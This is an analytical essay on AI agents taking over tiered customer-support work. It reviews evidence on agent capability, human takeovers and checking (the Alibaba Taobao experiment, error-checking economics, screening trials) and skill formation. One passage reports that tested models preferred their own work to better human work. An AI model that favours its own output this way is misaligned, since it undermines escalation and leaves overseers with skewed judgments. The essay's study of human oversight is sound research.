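METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs, and the people METR pays for comparison know as little about the background as a new hire would. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the work employees actually give to AI. The extrapolation to September 2026 is 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 and 9 minutes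 on real work inside these companies. The gap could be smaller than it looks if employees also give AI tasks that nobody could finish. Still, 12 minutes is closer to the length of a support case than to a work week, and a support manager would want a success rate well above 80%.

### Tests of judgment

Much of the disagreement between the judgment view and the moving-line view is about decisions that have no known correct answer to check against. Researchers have begun to test AI agents on such decisions, mostly in AI research, where they can compare the agents with experts.

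METR's November update included some of these tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But the best models' test designs improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year, so judgment isn't a fixed limit here either.

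Part of the gap comes from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results, has driven the gains in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Progress on such tasks is also harder to measure, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish.

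Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. An agent that favors its own work in this way would be bad at judging when to escalate a case.

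None of these tests involves a support case, so applying them to the upper tiers takes some guesswork. The result of a goodwill refund takes time to confirm, but the truth about a disputed payment may never come out. An agent may therefore learn to set refunds well before a bank can trust it to decide who is telling the truth about a disputed $700, even though the bank in the example reserves refunds for a more senior person.

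## What people add when they take over or check an agent's work

An agent that fails half of a bank's difficult cases leaves a lot of work for people, but they may get a case too late to rescue it or approve a wrong answer. The best evidence on takeovers comes from Alibaba, which gave some of its support workers an AI agent to supervise and compared them with colleagues who worked as before. The evidence on checking, mostly from online experiments and hospitals, suggests that checkers add less as the AI improves, unless someone carefully chooses what they check.

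### The Alibaba experiment

The experiment ran on Taobao from August 15 to August 31, 2024. Wang and colleagues report that Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent and 345 to a control group that worked without it. The data cover 680,676 of these workers' chats, including those from two weeks of ordinary work beforehand.

Software labeled 5.8% of the chats as eligible for the agent because they involved a standardized problem. In the treatment group, the agent answered these chats under a worker's supervision, and the same worker resolved the rest personally. The software also labeled the control group's chats, so the researchers could compare eligible chats with and without the agent.

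The agent made eligible chats about 15% shorter and lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a scale of one to five, though customers rated only 17% of chats. The main analysis, by day, shows no clear effect on repeat contacts about the same problem within seven days, but an analysis by hour shows a rise of 2.5 percentage points.

To see where people made a difference, the researchers sorted 11,069 supervised chats by how they went and matched each with a similar chat that a control worker had handled alone:

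| What happened in the supervised chat | Share | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm escalated it because the problem was beyond the agent (technical) | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| The algorithm escalated it because the customer showed frustration or doubt (emotional) | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.93 |
| The worker took over before the algorithm reacted | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
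| Nobody took over | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

The percentage changes in chat length given here differ from those in the paper. Wang and colleagues regress the logarithm of chat length and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small coefficients. A coefficient of b multiplies the length by e^b, so −0.646 means 48% shorter, not 65%, and 0.408 means 50% longer, not 41%.

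This agent was weak by current standards. People had to finish 65% of the chats it started, and the chats it completed alone made up only about 2% of all chats.

### Where the workers helped

Technical escalations most closely match the cases that managers expect upper-tier workers to resolve, and the workers resolved them as well as if they had handled the chat from the start. In one chat that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a customer had paid 653 yuan and got only 598 back. The agent looked up the refund order and replied that nothing was wrong. The worker who took over found that the customer hadn't claimed back a service fee, and refunded the rest.

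These chats took longer, but not all of the extra time was the worker's. Workers sent about ten messages after a technical takeover, while the average Taobao chat contains about fourteen. The agent may therefore have saved the worker some effort even when it failed, though the chats it fails at probably differ from the average chat in other ways.

Workers who stepped in on their own judgment also seem to have helped. Their customers came back slightly less often than customers a person had served throughout, which fits the idea that a person can notice trouble that software misses. But workers may also have picked the chats they thought they could fix, which would make them look better than they were.

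Roughly two-thirds of the fall in ratings came from chats that nobody took over. Judging by repeat contacts, the agent solved these customers' problems about as often as a person would have, but the customers liked the service less. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because of how the agent communicates. A company that cares about ratings might therefore want people working even on cases the agent can resolve, though a company that counts only resolved cases would have no reason to.

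### Why late rescues went badly

Emotional escalations went worst. The algorithm flagged these chats only after the customer had become frustrated, usually late in the chat. Wang and colleagues' averages imply that these customers had about seven exchanges with the agent before a person joined, compared with about three in technical escalations.

Workers also tried less hard with them. They sent 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 in technical escalations, and replied about a second more slowly. Language model scores of the transcripts indicated that they asked fewer questions, offered weaker solutions and took less initiative, but showed as much empathy. The researchers attribute this to learned helplessness, a term from psychology for giving up because effort seems pointless.

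That explanation is plausible, but a difference of one message in ten probably doesn't account for a drop of almost a full rating point. Some of the drop may come from how the researchers matched chats. They used the customer's first message, the type of problem and the worker's record, so matched chats began alike. But a supervised chat entered the emotional group only if the customer later became frustrated, while the matched customers in the control group may have stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have been unhappy with a person too. Random assignment supports only the comparison between the two groups of workers, not the comparisons between types of escalation.

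The same problem probably makes the agent look faster than it is, because the chats it finished alone are the ones where nothing visibly went wrong. It also makes those chats' low ratings harder to explain away.

Pay may also matter. Alibaba paid these gig workers by volume for eligible chats, whoever resolved the case, and Wang and colleagues mention a quality bonus only for the other chats. A salaried disputes specialist whose manager reviews the outcome might put more effort into an angry customer's case.

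### The chats that workers kept

Workers who supervised the agent did slightly better on the 94.2% of chats they still handled themselves, which became 1.8% shorter and were rated 0.09 points higher. They still had about three chats open at a time, but the agent now wrote the replies in some of them. They switched away from their own chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat looking elsewhere, out of more than 200 seconds.

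This effect was small, but it applied to so many chats that it made up for the lower ratings on the agent's chats. Across all chats, ratings didn't change by a statistically detectable amount.

It is the best experimental support for managers' common argument that people handle hard cases better when AI takes the easy ones. An agent that took more of the work might free up more of the workers' attention. But Alibaba kept the number of chats per worker the same during the experiment, and a company that wanted to save money would be tempted to raise that number.

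### One job or two

Wang and colleagues discuss whether some workers should only supervise or everyone should both supervise and resolve cases. Specialized supervisors might notice frustration earlier, and early takeovers went better than late ones. But they would spend all day with customers whom the agent had already annoyed. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, asks "who wants that?" in the Tuck School of Business article and suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for such workers. Specialized supervisors might also lose their skill at ordinary cases.

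A mixed job keeps workers in touch with ordinary customers and lets them give more attention to their own cases, but they may step in late because they are busy. A better alarm would reduce the delay. The experiment tested only the mixed job, so the argument for specialized supervisors is conjecture.

Having specialized supervisors also affects whether anyone moves up. At Alibaba, the workers who supervised the agent also kept resolving their other chats, so the experiment created no separate supervisor positions. A company could promote workers into specialized supervisor jobs, but it would need those jobs only as long as the agent needed watching.

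### Better AI leaves harder cases

The Alibaba experiment lasted 17 days with one agent, so it can't show what happens to takeovers as the AI improves. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, have some evidence from a Chinese online lender. AI phoned a random sample of borrowers with late payments for the first five days, and people took over on the sixth. People called a control group from the beginning.

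By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than people had. As at Alibaba, the people who took over repaired most of the damage but not all of it. The gap fell to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, then barely moved for the next 11 months. Borrowers who had first heard from AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of the next twelve payments.

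The lender upgraded its AI callers several times during the study and ran the old and new versions side by side. The biggest upgrade raised the amount collected in the first five days by 3 points. The workers who then took over were as skilled as before but collected 3 points less, because the remaining borrowers were harder to persuade.

Those AI callers date from 2021, before today's language models, and people may not stay better at persuasion. In another study of loan collection, *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, AI agents displayed the emotions the job required more accurately than employees did. When the emotion suited the situation, the agents outperformed employees by 49% to 94%. The borrowers did not know they were talking to AI.

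### When a check is worth making

When a worker takes over a task, the agent has usually failed already, so the worker can do little harm. A checker reviews answers that are mostly right and may make some of them wrong. Checking therefore reduces errors only if the checker fixes more errors than they introduce, and it is worthwhile only if avoiding those errors is worth more than the checker's time.

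Let e be the share of the agent's answers that are wrong, c the share of those that the checker catches and corrects, and w the share of right answers that the checker wrongly overturns. If a wrong answer costs the company L and a check costs K, checking pays when

L × [ec − (1 − e)w] > K

Suppose a checker catches 60% of errors and overturns 2% of correct answers:

| Agent's error rate | Errors caught per 100 cases | Correct answers overturned | Net errors removed |
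|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0 | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 2.0 | −1.4 |

The checker is equally careful in every row. When the agent's error rate is below w / (c + w), or about 3.2%, checking makes the results worse even if it is free.

Checking becomes too expensive before that point. If a worker who costs $30 an hour spends three minutes on each check, removing one error costs about $14 when the agent is wrong 20% of the time and about $136 when it is wrong 5% of the time. A bank might pay $136 to avoid wrongly refusing a $700 claim, but a shop would not pay that much to correct a delivery date.

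Errors also differ in how much harm they do. An agent that lets a thief empty an account does more damage than a checker who holds up a genuine refund for a day. At an error rate of 1%, checking still reduces total harm if the errors caught are more than 3.3 times as harmful as the ones the checker introduces. This is the best argument for having people check for rare, serious mistakes even when the agent is better on average.

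The error rate that matters is the one among the cases a checker sees. Suppose the agent is wrong in 1% of cases but can pick out 5% of its cases that contain half of its errors. The error rate among those cases is 10%, which is high enough for the same checker to improve the results. The company then needs a twentieth of the hours it would take to check every case, but nobody checks the cases that contain the other half of the errors.

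Small differences in how well an agent identifies its doubtful cases can matter more than small differences in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Greater accuracy therefore might not reduce the need for checkers, and that need could fall a lot even if accuracy stayed the same.

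### How many errors checkers catch

A catch rate of 60% is probably too high for routine checking. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an earlier study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that researchers had seeded with errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors. With a catch rate of 30%, a checker who overturns 2% of right answers does more harm than good once the agent's error rate falls below about 6%, instead of 3%.

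People often don't know they are missing errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. Many were highly confident while they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect and misread it. A refund to the wrong account is a similar error, since the agent's message to the customer would look normal.

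Better tools may not fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's record of its steps. Participants missed small errors with large consequences. With a new display that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

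People also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people searched images for a target and missed a larger share of the targets when they were rarer. In one of the studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one. Combining several people's judgments made this worse, because a majority vote repeats a mistake that most people make.

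False alarms also became less common as the targets got rarer. A checker who sees hardly any errors probably approves almost everything, so the table above is likely too pessimistic about an agent that is wrong 1% of the time. The checker might overturn very few right answers but also catch very few wrong ones, and the company would be paying for approvals that rarely change the outcome.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep checkers attentive rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. This is because a bonus for accuracy would hardly distinguish careful checkers from idle ones when errors are rare. If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, a checker who approves everything is right in 80% of cases, and one who catches 60% of errors without introducing new ones is right in 92%.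 If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the figures are 99% and 99.6%.

Bastani and Cachon conclude that a company may even prefer less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. In an older experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, which Harvard D3 describes, recruiters whose AI was about 75% accurate spent longer on each application and did better than those whose AI was about 85% accurate. But a company can't count on this advantage for long, since at some point an AI on its own will beat an alert person with a mediocre one. Bastani and Cachon also suggest choosing AI that fails predictably, so that people know where to look, which seems more useful to a support department.

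### When the AI is better than the person

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 published papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

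The same three researchers found a similar pattern in 2024, when they combined 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the second figure. Working together raised performance by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI and lowered it by 0.54 when the AI was better.

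If this holds for support, the same review process at a bank's disputes desk could help at first and do harm later. A specialist who is better than the agent improves its draft findings, but after a few upgrades to the agent, that specialist could overrule it when it is right.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss reported in 2024 disappeared when the researchers used only studies from 2022 and 2023. The experiments vary widely, and few of them tested AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations worked better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they treat this as an idea for further experiments. If that holds, it would be better for the agent to gather a customer's records while the specialist questions the customer than for the specialist to approve the agent's decision.

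The results of a trial of open-ended medical diagnosis are consistent with the averages. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly above the 74% for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

People add something only in cases where the AI is wrong and they are right, and such cases may be few. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini on knowledge, reading of long texts and detection of deception. The model was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the questions. Letting people decide when the model was unsure raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the model's confidence was about the same on right and wrong answers.

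The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure of. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy did not improve significantly.

The deception questions are closest to the $700 card payment, where the specialist has to judge whether the customer is telling the truth. People were about equal to the model on one of the three sets (83.3% against 81.7%) and behind it on the other two. They had no training in detecting lies, and GPT-5-mini was far from the best model available, so the test is weak evidence about whether an experienced specialist would beat a current agent. But it does count against the idea that people in general have a lasting advantage at judging honesty.

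### What people add as the model improves

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, come closest to measuring how the human contribution changes with a better model. In the first stage of their online experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and could look things up.

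People beat the model when it was unsure. On statements that it rated 50% likely to be true, where following it would be no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When the model's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it. They spent about 40% less time on statements it was certain were true than on those it was least sure about, but they still overruled it too often. The researchers attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information, and less to distrust of the AI.

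The best arrangement was to let the model decide when it was confident and give people the rest. In a second stage, this was 74.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% for the model alone and 72.3% when people decided everything with the model's help. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points when people didn't see the model's estimates for their statements, so almost all of the benefit came from dividing the statements well rather than from people and AI working on the same ones.

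In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, which can search the web and was right 86.4% of the time:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that people should decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain over leaving everything to the model | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Statements given to people per extra right answer | about 20 | about 35 |

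If people decided every statement with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, below what Sol achieves alone. Requiring a person to make every decision would therefore raise the company's costs and reduce accuracy.

The estimate assumes that people respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o, which nobody has tested. The participants were members of the public checking facts, and a disputes specialist with years of practice might add more on the doubtful cases. But when the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they judged that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answer keys, so the possible gain from people may be smaller than 0.4 points.

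As agents improve, the share of cases escalated to people falls more slowly than the value people add to those cases. A company that looks only at its escalation rate might conclude that it still needs people for one case in seven, although it could automate those cases with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Letting AI decide where people look

A trial tested a similar division of work in Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every scan. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one in which AI decided how many radiologists read each scan (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

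In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Among women screened with AI, 1.55 per 1,000 received a cancer diagnosis between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Sánchez also reports that, in earlier analyses of the same trial, detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

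The trial is much stronger evidence than most studies of oversight because it was large and randomized, and it measured what happened to the women. It also shows that trained people can find rare problems. Fewer than 1% of women screened have cancer, so false alarms outnumber the cancers found. Screening is still worthwhile because missing a cancer, which can kill, is much worse than a false alarm, which leads to further tests.

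But the trial doesn't show how much the radiologists add, because no group had its scans read by AI alone. The gain could have come from directing attention where it was needed, from the marks on the scans, or from both, and a better AI might have done as well with fewer radiologists.

Newer systems make that plausible. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. The system caught 54.1% of the cancers that appeared within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, and was nearly as good at clearing healthy women. In a simulation where it replaced the second reader, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%.

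Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead radiologists. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A bank would risk the same problem if it showed its specialist the agent's proposed finding before the specialist had read the records. Having the specialist decide first could reduce that risk.

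When 12 British screening sites began using Google's system, their scans differed from those in the earlier study, and staff had to readjust the threshold at which it raised an alarm. A radiologist checking one scan at a time would have had trouble noticing this. Someone had to compare the system's results across thousands of scans with what they expected. AI support agents need the same kind of oversight, for example after a bank changes its refund rules, and it could remain useful long after checking individual answers is no longer worthwhile. But a few analysts can do it for an entire support department, so it would employ very few of the displaced tier-1 workers.

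## Whether support workers still build the expertise the upper tiers need

Support workers learn much of what they know by handling cases. Field studies show how that learning changes when tier-1 workers have an AI assistant, but there is much less evidence about what happens to it when an AI agent handles the cases instead.

### How fast new workers improve with an assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. Their chats averaged about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong. From late 2020, the company gave some of them an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The vendor had trained it on past chats, labeling those from top performers so that it would learn their habits. The company could introduce it to only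 a few workers at a time, which let the researchers compare those who had it with those who didn't.

Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more cases per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth didn't get faster. Without the assistant, new workers took eight to ten months to go from 1.8 to about 2.5 cases an hour. Those who had it from the start reached that rate in two months and resolved more than three cases an hour after five months.

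Managers decided who got the assistant first, so the timing wasn't random. The estimated gains were at least as large when the researchers relied only on the date a worker's team started using it, which is harder for a manager to base on one person's performance.

A faster worker hasn't necessarily learned anything and may just be sending what the software writes. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at chats during outages, when the assistant made no suggestions. Workers who had used the assistant for a month were hardly faster during outages than they had been before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were faster. Only workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement. The researchers think people learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts.

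This is encouraging but weak evidence of learning. Outages were rare, and the time savings looked larger during outages (15% to 25%) than when the assistant was working (10% to 15%). If the assistant helps at all, the savings should be smaller without it, so the chats during outages probably differed in some way. The researchers also had data on how long those chats took but not on whether workers resolved them.

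### What happens to the strongest workers

The most skilled workers at the software company resolved slightly fewer of their cases once they had the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. They still followed its suggestions increasingly often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted them or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of working out a better one.

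*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger, randomized experiment on Taobao. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 workers an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution, while another 3,045 worked without it. Average customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of workers and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth. The top group's customers were also slightly more likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

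Ni and colleagues think the best workers used the time they saved to handle other chats, which kept customers waiting. That may be right, but the size of the loss is hard to believe. These workers used the suggestions in only 18% of their chats, so if all the harm fell on those chats, each one lost about 1.5 points because of two lines of suggested text. Everyone in the experiment had been in the job for less than a year, so the top fifth were talented newcomers, and the result is weak evidence about experienced specialists.

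Repeat contacts didn't change overall. The researchers point out that Alibaba's procedures limit what a worker may offer a customer, and the assistant didn't change those procedures. Likewise, an assistant wouldn't change the rule at the bank in the lost-wallet example that only a supervisor may grant goodwill refunds.

In a third experiment, Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied 138 workers and about 250,000 conversations over a year. Workers with AI suggestions replied 22% faster, and the suggestions helped newcomers as much as nearly five months of experience would, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. But the suggestions barely improved the mood of customers with repeat complaints, which were often about problems the worker couldn't fix, such as recurring late deliveries. If a chatbot had already failed a customer, a quick reply from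 a person could backfire because the customer suspected another bot, and waiting a little longer worked better. The workers may have sensed some of this, since the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* show that they used slightly fewer suggestions after a chatbot had failed to understand the customer.

When an AI agent runs tier 1, most customers who reach an upper tier have just been through something like this. So the evidence that assistants speed up learning comes mainly from work the agent would take over, and the assistants helped less with the kind of case that would remain. But the assistants in the first and third studies date from 2020 and 2021, and a current one might do better.

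### More capable workers, fewer openings

These results support two nearly opposite conclusions about moving up. The hopeful one is that an assistant trains people for the upper tiers in a fraction of the usual time. New workers at the software company were also less likely to quit, so more of them would stay long enough to be promoted. The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, shortening those chats by 14%, compared with 10% for the most common problems. A newcomer who has learned to handle unusual problems is a better candidate for an upper tier.

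On the other hand, an assistant spreads what the experts know, which makes being an expert less valuable. After the assistant was introduced, weaker workers' chats became more like the strongest workers' chats in wording. Customers had asked for a manager in about 6% of chats, and the assistant cut that share by nearly a quarter.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on how many of these customers a manager took over. But if escalations fell by a quarter, the illustrative department with 77 upper-tier workers would need only 58. If a fifth of its upper-tier workers left each year, it could go more than a year without filling a vacancy, while its tier-1 workers became better qualified for promotion.

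Both conclusions can be true, because one is about how many people could do upper-tier work and the other is about how much of that work there is. The amount of work matters more for workers hoping to move up. A department that already has several good candidates for each opening gains little from more, and the assistant makes each of them easier to replace. That would tend to lower pay, as it did for the inventory clerks in Autor and Thompson's research. This is still a prediction, because none of the three experiments tracked promotions or wages.

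The spread of knowledge may also slow by itself. The assistant learned from the best workers' chats, and those workers now write fewer replies of their own. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that later versions will have less to learn from, and suggest paying people for the examples they provide. One manager told them that some contact centers already have skilled workers review the AI's suggestions and write better ones, a step up for those workers, though the new job is to put what they know into the software.

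### Whether people lose skills they already have

Workers who reach an upper tier will probably use AI there too, and may forget how to work without it. Much of the evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and software can mark them on the screen.

A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had started using AI for some of their patients. Sánchez reports that it compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

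The study was not randomized, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists several objections that critics raised. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become less skilled.

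*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
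|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, only the rise to 39.5% was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but there is no good evidence that they learned from it or that anyone lost skill. Some of these doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a small gain or loss in skill.

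The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone, but a bank would keep using it. A disputes specialist who approves an agent's draft findings all morning and decides a few cases alone in the afternoon is in the position of the Polish doctors, so the Polish study is more relevant here as well as more worrying.

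People who are learning something new may be more at risk than experts. Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar programming tool, some with an AI assistant. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, the assistant could produce the correct code at any time. Participants knew a quiz would follow. Those with the assistant understood the ideas less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors, especially if they had used it passively, according to *Brainrot* (2026). They also weren't significantly faster. The Decoder describes experiments in which 10 to 15 minutes of AI help made people worse at similar problems afterwards and quicker to give up.

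Feedback may explain why this differs from the outage results, where the workers who relied most on the assistant learned the most. A support worker who sends a suggested reply finds out within a minute whether it helped, but a programmer who pastes in working code learns nothing about why it works. A specialist who approves draft findings is more like the programmer, because customers who disagree with a finding may take weeks to say so, and many never will.

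No published experiment appears to measure skill loss in support workers directly. Alibaba gave its assistant to everyone the day after its experiment ended, so nobody could see how the workers who had used it would do without it. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) is a registered workplace trial with "subsequent learning" among its outcomes, but it runs until the end of December 2026. It also tracks pitch and win rates, so it probably concerns sales staff.

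### Where specialists would learn without tier 1

Workers who use an AI assistant still have cases to learn from, but they lose those cases if an agent takes over tier 1. Even Alibaba's agent, in the experiment described earlier, left workers about 94% of their chats.

Losing the easiest cases would probably do little harm to workers' expertise. At the software company, two topics made up half of all chats, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that even a novice probably knows how to reset a password. Replacing lost bank cards for a second year won't make someone much better at judging disputed payments. Recording hundreds of customers' descriptions of such payments might, but AI agents can take those calls too. Tier 1 also supplies trainers. At the European financial company studied in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025), all the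 trainers had started out taking calls.

A company could reserve some cases for people to learn on instead of giving them to the agent. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this choice. Keeping a person on work that AI does better lowers the company's output now, but the person learns by doing it and is more useful when the AI fails. The cost of training people this way depends heavily on how many of them stay, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-center workers leave every year.

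Suppose the illustrative department's agents now escalate only 1% of its 100,000 monthly cases, so that it employs eight specialists. If a fifth of them leave each year, it needs 1.6 new ones a year. Suppose also that becoming a specialist takes two years of practice on ordinary cases:

- If 60% of trainees leave each year, only 16% finish. The department must start ten trainees a year and will have about nine at any time, which is more than its number of specialists.
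- If only 20% leave each year, 64% finish. It then needs to start two or three a year and will have about four at any time.

Nine trainees who each handle 650 cases a month would take about 6% of all cases back from the AI agents. Most companies could afford to train specialists this way, but it creates few jobs, and the company pays years before it benefits. Hiring a specialist whom another company has trained is cheaper, but companies can't all do that. Companies may not create the apprenticeships that Autor and Thompson expect, because the job might not exist in five years.

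The shortage would also take a while to appear. When agents first take over tier 1, the department has 154 experienced workers to choose from and hardly any openings. It would run short only after those people had moved on to other work or their knowledge had gone out of date. If the agents improve as fast as the moving-line view predicts, they may take over the specialists' cases before that happens. The training problem is therefore most serious if the judgment view is right, because the department would then need a steady supply of experts for decades.

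### Practicing on simulated customers

One answer to the training problem is to replace real tier-1 cases with simulated ones. A language model can play the customer, as it does in benchmarks for AI agents, so a trainee can practice on a hundred angry callers in a week without upsetting any real customers.

The best evidence on this question comes from counseling, which has something in common with calming a customer. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) reports a randomized study of 94 beginners who practiced on simulated clients. Practice alone didn't improve their skills enough and may have made them less empathetic. Beginners who also got feedback from an AI got better at showing empathy, reflecting back what a client had said and asking useful questions. In a later trial in a graduate psychotherapy course, *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated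 Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students often argued for their own answers instead of simply accepting the AI's feedback.

Feedback also improved performance in Fouarge and colleagues' study of about 150 call-center workers. Their trainers used to pick three calls per worker to discuss. In 2023, the trainers of two teams began to receive an AI analysis of every call, which the workers never saw directly. Handle time fell by about 10%. Newer workers improved by 17%, partly because they put customers on hold less often to look for help, and longer-serving ones improved by 7%. All of them were taking real calls every day, so the study shows that better coaching helps workers get more out of experience, but not that coaching can replace it.

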